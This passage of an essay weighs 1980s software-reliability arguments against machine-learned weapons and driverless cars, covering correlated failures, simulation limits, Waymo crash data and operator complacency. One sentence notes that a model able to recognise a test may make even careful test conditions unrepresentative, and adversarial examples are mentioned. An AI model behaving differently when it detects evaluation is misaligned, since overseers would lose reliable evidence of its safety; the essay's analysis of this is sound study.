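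John Knight and Leveson studied whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes, a question the Eastport panel also raised. They had 27 versions of one program written independently and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Learned systems have the same weakness. An adversarial example designed for one network often fools another. Buying weapons from several suppliers may therefore give less protection than it appears to, particularly if the suppliers train on similar data.

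Faster computers have made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. A thousand computers, each working a thousand times faster than real time, could run three billion simulated hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this was progress, but pointed out that doubt then shifts to the simulator and the program that checks each answer. Another billion simulated hours will not reduce a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something fatal. They still thought there were limits to what anyone could credibly claim about a system before it had been in operation, although they did not think the same numerical limit applied to everything.

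The rule of three holds only if the tests are a fair sample of actual use, and scripted interceptions are not. The argument about testing before first use still holds in full. Machine learning adds another reason for it, because even a careful copy of the real conditions may not be a fair sample if a model can recognise a test.

### Driverless cars

The best evidence against Parnas's warning about machine learning comes from driving, a dangerous job that learned software now does every day. Waymo has published data on more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Over the whole distance, that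 is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023, or 82 per cent fewer. There were 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the doubts are about how the comparison was made. Waymo produced the figures itself. It also raised the human rate by 32 per cent to allow for minor injury crashes that drivers never report (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.86, and Waymo's rate would still be 77 per cent lower.

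An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar result after examining about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people did. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

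Other critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think it unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The comparison might mostly measure the benefit of automatic braking. Khlaaf and West cite similar complaints about misleading human benchmarks when they reject average human performance as a standard for weapons. These objections matter to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with good brakes, but the robotaxis still seriously injured few people.

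The record is still too short to show much about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it has fewer than one per 100 million miles. Waymo's published data cover fewer miles than that, and one of its cars was involved in a fatal crash in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit it from behind and another car then ran him over. But at its present rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo will have several times as much data within a few years.

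This is a success for learned software that Parnas's column gives no reason to expect. But Waymo has advantages that weapons developers lack. Quartz (2026) reports that the crash data come only from city roads that the company had already mapped. The cars meet the same kinds of junction millions of times, a failure usually affects one or two vehicles, and the company can stop the service. Crashes also leave evidence, and Waymo has to report to federal regulators any contact with a person, vehicle or property.

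Wars produce very little of the data needed to show that a weapon rarely makes mistakes. To show that an air-defence weapon attacks a friendly or civilian aircraft in fewer than one engagement in 10,000, a government would need 30,000 engagements without a mistake. Patriot batteries had about 11 engagements in the invasion of Iraq. Small drones in Ukraine may provide data from many more, but changes in tactics soon make those data out of date, and an army that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may record the attack as a success.

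Most importantly, hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a driverless car fail. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco who did try found that they could immobilise one by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. The cars had driven for years among careless people without meeting that problem. An army would look for such tricks systematically and save the most effective ones until it needed them.

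### Machines that are usually right

The argument that people need time to judge still applies as software improves. Parnas wrote in 2017 that programs which almost always work are dangerous "because we learn to depend on them". If a program makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 a day, she will encounter one about every 20 days. Like Patriot's operators, she gets little practice at recognising mistakes. A neural network also lacks the readable rules of DARPA's expert systems. A language model can write an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the officer needs independent evidence and time to consult it.

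The table gives a verdict on each of the old arguments as it applies to machine-learned systems.

| Argument of the 1980s | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes of input can have large effects, so passing some tests proves little about other cases | Holds in changed form | Networks are mostly continuous, but an attacker can find tiny changes that flip the answer |
| Nobody can write a trustworthy specification | Holds in changed form | Training makes it possible to build without one, but the choice of data and reward can be wrong in the same ways |
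| Software becomes reliable through repairs, and a nuclear attack leaves no time for them | Holds | Retraining is quick, but it can cause new errors and is no help during a single short attack |
| Proofs work only for very small programs | Fails | Proofs now cover thousands of lines of code and limited properties of large networks |
| A proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the world | Holds | Proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend on both |
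| Automatic programming will not change much | Fails | Language models write useful programs from ordinary English |
| Rule-of-thumb AI is unpredictable and therefore unfit for important tasks | Holds in changed form | Learned systems can earn trust through long use in familiar conditions, as robotaxis have, but they may fail outside them |
| Separate teams or suppliers will not protect against shared errors | Holds | Independently written programs fail together, and one adversarial example can fool several networks |
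| Tests cannot establish very high reliability before first use | Holds | The necessary number of tests is the same for any kind of software |
| No realistic trial is possible against an enemy who adapts | Holds for large or rare wars | Frequent small engagements give partial evidence, which new tactics soon make out of date |
| People need time and independent evidence to judge a machine's output | Holds | Rarer errors are harder to notice, and trained networks have no readable rules to check |
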